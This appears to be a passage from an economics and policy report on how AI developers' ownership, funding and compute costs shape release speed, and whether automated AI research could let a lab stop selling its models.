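### Who uses low prices and open weights

Rich developers that don't depend on selling models may feel little need for quick sales, but they can increase that need at competitors that do depend on them, as Meta and SpaceX did in the July 2026 price war. Every cheap or free model shortens the time OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn money from their own models.

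Some developers may gain from lower model prices. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted in Big Technology, argues that lower margins on models help every other part of the AI industry, from power and chips to software. Meta uses AI throughout its apps, so cheaper models could reduce its costs even if it earned nothing from them. SpaceX's interest is more complicated, because a price war could weaken Anthropic, its tenant.

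Whether a company publishes its model weights is a useful sign of what it wants. A developer that relies on token charges gives up some of that income when it publishes a model. Meta can publish weights because advertising funds the company, and DeepSeek can because Liang and his investors fund it. Mistral publishes them because customers who fear dependence on a foreign supplier will pay for control. Developers can't recall weights once they are published, so these companies need to finish more of their safety testing before release.

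### Owners, founders and missions

A developer's ownership structure affects whether it can refuse its funders' demands for a quick release. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, a committee of the foundation can halt a release on safety grounds, and directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding such questions. On paper, this protection is stronger than Anthropic's general duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

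Neither company has released models noticeably more slowly as a result. A public benefit duty allows directors to give up profit but rarely requires it, and owners can remove the duty. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had quietly dropped its public benefit status the year before.

At several other developers, the founders with voting control have themselves pushed for speed. Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, hold about half of Alphabet's votes, and Brin urged Google's staff to move faster. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes and personally led its hiring drive. At SpaceX, 39% of the shares are Class B, a type that companies usually create to give insiders extra votes. If each has ten votes and other shares have one, a common ratio, the Class B shares carry about 87% of the total. Musk also runs a company that hurried to build data centres faster than almost anyone else.

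A developer's mission can also speed up or slow down its releases. Anthropic's leaders believe they can raise safety standards across the industry by competing successfully. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the forces behind this strategy are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Someone who believes that has a reason to release good models quickly even if they don't need the money.

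*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate. Calvin objected, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Investors evidently tolerate limits on their power when they want a stake in a company badly enough. DeepSeek's investors agreed to have no votes, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delays. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample to some critics' argument that ownership can't matter for long because investors and chip suppliers will abandon any company that puts safety before profit. That argument would be much stronger for a company in the position of OpenAI, which had to settle for a smaller funding round than it wanted.

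### Leading pressures compared

The confidence ratings below are judgements about how well each company's behaviour separates the leading pressure from the others.

| Type of developer | Leading pressure | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must raise money soon (OpenAI) | Investors, who want growing revenue | Brockman's memo and the reduced funding round; shelving GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against it | Medium |
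| Loss-making and listed (Z.ai, MiniMax) | Share price and customers together | Shares react to model news; most revenue now comes from usage charges | Medium |
| Newly listed with large reserves (Anthropic) | Customers moving to rivals | Opus 5.5 came out as spending moved to Astra; releases paused once Fable 5.2 was on sale | Medium |
| Division of a profitable company (Google) | Rivals that could draw people away from Search | Google sped up after ChatGPT without becoming poorer | Medium to high |
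| Division of a profitable company (Meta) | Investors and recruits | It releases models that earn nothing directly | Low to medium |
| Part of an industrial group (SpaceX) | Investors, who want full data centres | It leases chips to competitors, but also sells Grok cheaply | Low |
| Relies on an owner or a state (DeepSeek) | Getting enough chips; little pressure to release | Most first-round investors gave up their votes; weights are open and prices low | Medium |
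| Relies partly on a state (Mistral) | Customers who want an independent supplier | Its funders and its open-weight strategy | Low |
| No product (Safe Superintelligence) | Keeping staff and investors | It raised money without releasing anything, and Meta hired its chief executive | Low |

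## Whether automated AI research reduces the need for outside revenue

All the developers compared so far need money from customers, investors, an owner or a state. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI, might free them from customers at least. The argument has four steps:

1. AI can replace research staff.
2. A developer that uses a new model internally builds the next one faster.
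3. The extra speed becomes worth more to the developer than customers would pay for the model.
4. The developer can therefore stop selling its models.

The first two steps are already partly true, but the last two are much more doubtful because automated researchers run on chips that somebody has to pay for.

### How much of the research AI can do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

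Research also requires judgement about what to try next. To test this judgement in Claude models, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

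Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running finished models.

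Replacing every researcher would also save only a limited amount of money. Epoch AI estimates that compute accounted for $6.8 billion of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in 2025, so at least 70% of that spending would have remained even if AI had done all the staff's work for free.

AI labour also costs money. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $5.75 million, nearly six times the salary of a researcher who earns $1 million a year. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this kind of use at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but if customers would have bought the same computing time, OpenAI gives up roughly the customer price by using it internally.

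If the use of agents doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold, so the growth must slow soon. So far, though, automation has increased the demand for compute.

### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence on the second step comes from the testing organisation METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

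The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis.

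Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

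Both statements could be true, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if new ideas were getting harder to find, for example. Companies also use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for anything from an AI system that writes code to one that designs its own successor without human help.

Some of the most striking figures on automated AI research measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked in its research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not whether the agents discovered anything. At Anthropic, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

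Even accurate estimates of individual output would overstate the effect on the whole company. Suppose AI does 80% of a 100-day project eight times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. The project then takes 10 + 20 = 30 days, which is 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

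A developer can use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so a research speed-up is not by itself a reason to withhold the model. But selling it lets rivals use it for their own research. Suppose a new model doubles its developer's pace, while a rival's own model raises the rival's pace by half. In six months, the developer makes 12 months of normal progress and the rival makes nine. If the rival could buy the better model and also double its pace, the developer would lose that three-month gain on the rival.

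Anthropic takes the risk of helping rivals seriously. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. But a company worried about this could refuse to sell to rivals and still serve banks, hospitals and software firms. It would lose only a small part of its sales, and the refusal would work as long as rivals couldn't get access through someone else.

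### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The main objection to the argument is that research needs compute as well as ideas. If a thousand new researchers have to share the same chips, many of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. It shows how strongly companies change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from this relationship:

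ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and *σ* is 2.58, a company uses about six times as much compute per person. If *σ* is zero, compute per person stays the same, because each person needs a fixed number of chips.

The number matters a great deal if AI makes research labour abundant. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, labour then grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed:

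| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The first version measures compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning labour can replace compute fairly easily.

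The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. As models grow, the same chips can run fewer of these experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

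Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the ratio was very different by 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), where a commenter adds that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

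A common Nvidia chip, the H100, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion, including $2.4 billion for serving customers. The remaining $6.5 billion would have paid for more than 40 such training runs.

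The final training of most models probably takes only a small part of Anthropic's research budget. Much of the rest must go to experiments, training runs that never become products, and AI agents. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement between the two estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* cites estimates that each doubling of research effort leads to between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings in the efficiency of AI software. If AI supplied the effort, progress could keep accelerating at any value above one. But the review finds mixed evidence on whether limited compute would hinder this. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models do.

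There is evidence on both sides of that question:

- Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two well-known models. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. Even so, he concludes that a limit on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically.
- Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements help only in large models. The transformer design, for example, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale.
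- Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such improvements make progress harder without more chips. He thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish data that would test this.

In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents spent a total of 800 hours on a question in AI safety, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Cheap AI labour can produce many promising ideas, but testing them on a frontier model still takes a lot of compute.

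Once AI does the research, labour also runs on chips, so the debate about whether labour can replace experiments matters less for revenue, in one respect, than it first appears. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for their experiments and for training the final model, and any of the three could become a bottleneck. A developer will want more chips either way, to run more researchers if labour can replace experiments or to run more experiments if it can't.

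Better algorithms can let a developer run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect for a fixed stock of chips but leaves out the computing needs of training and experiments. A developer could therefore make faster progress without more money. But a rival with similar algorithms and twice as many chips would probably progress faster still, so money would remain an advantage.

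### What a chip-hour is worth

The third step of the argument compares the value of using a model for research with what customers would pay for it. Suppose a developer can rent a chip for $2 an hour and earn $6 an hour by serving customers with it. If the developer sells an hour it could have used for research, it can use the money to rent three hours for research.

Now suppose the developer already has 1,000 hours. It sells 400 of them for $2,400, keeps 600 for research and spends all the income on more chips:

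| Price of an extra chip-hour | Extra hours bought | Total hours for research |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| $4 | 600 | 1,200 |
| $6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| $12 | 200 | 800 |
| None for sale | 0 | 600 |

Without any sales, the developer would have 1,000 hours for research. Selling therefore speeds up research as long as an extra hour costs less than $6, however valuable the research is. If research becomes ten times as valuable, the developer has even more reason to sell one hour and buy three. When no more chips are for sale, every hour it sells is an hour lost to research, which makes the third step of the argument plausible.

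Anthropic seems to be much closer to the first row than the last. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so a dollar of serving compute brought in about $6.70 before other selling costs. Extra compute costs more than average, as Anthropic's short-term deals show. But even at three times the average price, the revenue from one hour of compute would pay for more than two hours.

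New chips may take a year to arrive, though, so the developer would give up one hour of research now for three hours a year later. It would refuse only if it expected research time to lose more than two thirds of its value over that year, which it might expect in a close race to automate research. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's 2025 remark that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can help make better AI systems.

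In a shortage, a single company can usually get more chips by outbidding others, even if the total supply is fixed. In 2026 the price of the servers DeepSeek wanted rose by more than a quarter in four months. If every developer spends its sales revenue on the same chips, prices will keep rising towards what customers pay for computing time. A company that stops selling will then have trouble outbidding companies that still have customers. Scarcity makes each chip-hour more valuable for research but can also make revenue more important.

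### Paying the bills without customers

Even a developer that values research above sales has to pay for its chips. In the example, 1,000 hours cost $2,000. At $6 an hour, the developer must sell a third of its time to cover that bill:

smallest share it must sell = cost of a chip-hour ÷ revenue from a chip-hour

The share would rise to two thirds if competition pushed revenue down to $3 an hour, and fall to a tenth if a much better model earned $20 an hour. Automated research could therefore let a developer keep more of its chips if it led to models that customers would pay more for. But the developer would have to keep selling those models or find somebody else to pay.

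Anthropic already seems to be devoting a smaller share of its compute spending to customers, down from an estimated 40% in 2025 to about 27% in the first half of 2026. These estimates come from different sources, so the size of the change is uncertain. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly over the same period, which means it was serving customers more cheaply rather than turning them away.

The company's June reserves and the proceeds of its share sale total about $213 billion. If all of that were available, it could stop selling and still make its contracted payments until about the end of 2028, ignoring salaries and other costs. A company confident of automating research within a year or two could risk doing this, but if it were wrong, it would be left with huge bills and no customers.

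Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company wants both automated research and outside money. Mowshowitz says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He also expects the company to need still more compute. Anthropic presented this plan to investors shortly before its record share sale, so its hopes for automated research have helped it raise outside money.

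In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic predicts that if AI could build its own successors, progress would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. A developer would then spend less on researchers but might want to spend far more on chips.

### Three ways to fund a developer that stops releasing

Investors betting on future success are the most obvious alternative to customers as a source of funding. The Information reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to build AI that does AI research, and Inherent raised $50 million for a similar goal. Ricursive, which makes AI tools for designing chips, raised $300 million. The three companies' combined $1 billion would cover about eight days of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026.

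Investors might provide much more if they expected an enormous payoff. Suppose a developer offers 10% of itself for $50 billion and will be worth either $10 trillion or nothing. The stake would pay $1 trillion if the developer succeeded, so investors would break even at a 5% chance of success. If they lowered their estimate to 3%, the stake would be worth only $30 billion to them. A company funded this way would have to keep investors confident, probably through demonstrations, and a small drop in their expectations could end its funding.

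A developer could also make money by using its model itself, for example to trade shares, design drugs or write software. DeepSeek comes closest, because it grew out of a hedge fund that used AI to trade. But DeepSeek published its language models, so the fund's profits did not depend on keeping them secret. Even DeepSeek turned to outside investors when it wanted more chips.

A trading business with a 20% annual return would need about $350 billion of capital to earn the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay for compute over 12 months. Trades by a fund that large would also move prices against it. Drugs could be equally valuable, but Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use.

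Selling finished work is more promising. A developer could use a secret model to write software or design materials, then sell the results. It would still need customers, but they wouldn't need access to the model. This would reduce the pressure for a general release without reducing the need for revenue.

A state is the third possible funder. It can borrow more cheaply than any company, wait longer for a return, and may prefer that nobody else has the model. But Anthropic's compute payments for the next year are nearly three times NASA's annual budget of about $25 billion, so a government would have to treat AI as an extremely high priority to cover them. It might also want control over what the company builds and who uses it. If it feared another country was ahead, it could demand speed as urgently as customers do.

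| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness | Remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors paying for promise | Can provide money before there is a product | Confidence can disappear quickly | To demonstrate progress |
| Profits made in-house | The developer keeps both the model and control | Few businesses are large and quick enough | To earn money from trading or finished work |
| A state | Can pay for years without a return | Political control, and funding that may change | To serve national aims and stay ahead of other countries |

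All three are more realistic for a developer that wants to withhold one model than for one that wants to stop selling altogether. A developer that withholds one model can keep selling older models while investors or a government pay for part of the research.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait limits the internal use that the argument depends on. During the wait, the company won't use a new frontier model in research on better ones, but it can still test or sell the model.

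The progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose the old model lets Anthropic work at twice its normal pace and the new one would raise that to 2.2 times. During a 14-day wait, the company makes 28 days of normal progress instead of 30.8, and it can make up the difference in about 1.3 days with the new model. If the new model would raise the pace to four times normal, the company loses 28 days of normal progress, which takes a week to make up. The wait therefore delays research only slightly today but would matter more as automation improved.

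Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait per generation of Claude is hopelessly short. Even if dangerous AI is six generations away once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days.

A longer wait before developers can use new models in research could encourage them to release those models sooner. Amodei has suggested that the law might bar a developer from using its new model in research for 90 days. The developer could still earn money from the model during that time, and it would give up less by selling early because it couldn't yet use the model to get ahead. A research wait would slow self-improvement, but lawmakers who also wanted longer testing would need a separate rule for releases.

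Outsiders also need a way to check that a company is keeping its promise. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. They could check which models the company's researchers are using.

### Signs that developers need customers less

| What to measure | Evidence in 2026 | What would suggest a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used for customers | About 27% at Anthropic in the first half | It keeps falling while the company turns paying customers away |
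| Revenue from an hour of serving compared with the price of an extra chip-hour | More than 6 to 1 on average at Anthropic, but lower for extra compute | It falls to 1 to 1 or below |
| Time between internal use and general release | Often weeks or a few months | It grows even when safeguards and servers are ready |
| Research speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 1.8 times at Anthropic | It keeps rising with little extra compute |
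| Money raised by companies that sell nothing | Hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars each | Tens of billions, renewed over several years |

No single sign would be enough to show that automated research had reduced a developer's need for outside revenue. A company might delay a release because its safety filters were weak, and the share of its compute that goes to customers might fall because it had found ways to serve them with less. The strongest evidence would be a developer keeping a finished model to itself for many months despite having willing customers and the spare chips to serve them.

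Most of these figures are private. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustrative example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

They also want companies to move compute away from that research. In a second illustration, the share of compute used for the research falls to 19% and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. A rule like this would make developers depend more on sales, at least if customers wanted the extra capacity. It could slow research while increasing the pressure to have a good product to sell.

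Disclosure would require a clear definition of research that improves capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) warn that companies may relabel their work to stay under a limit. They would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. An agent that fixes bugs in a customer product, for example, might produce tools that also speed up the next training run.

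OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September article of the same name, compares the company's use of agents with its spending on human labour. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. If they kept publishing it for unreleased models, outsiders could see whether the gap between internal and public models was growing.

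According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will have met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The prospectus says Anthropic "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the threshold measures the speed of progress, and a company could pass it while needing more revenue from customers than ever to pay for its chips.
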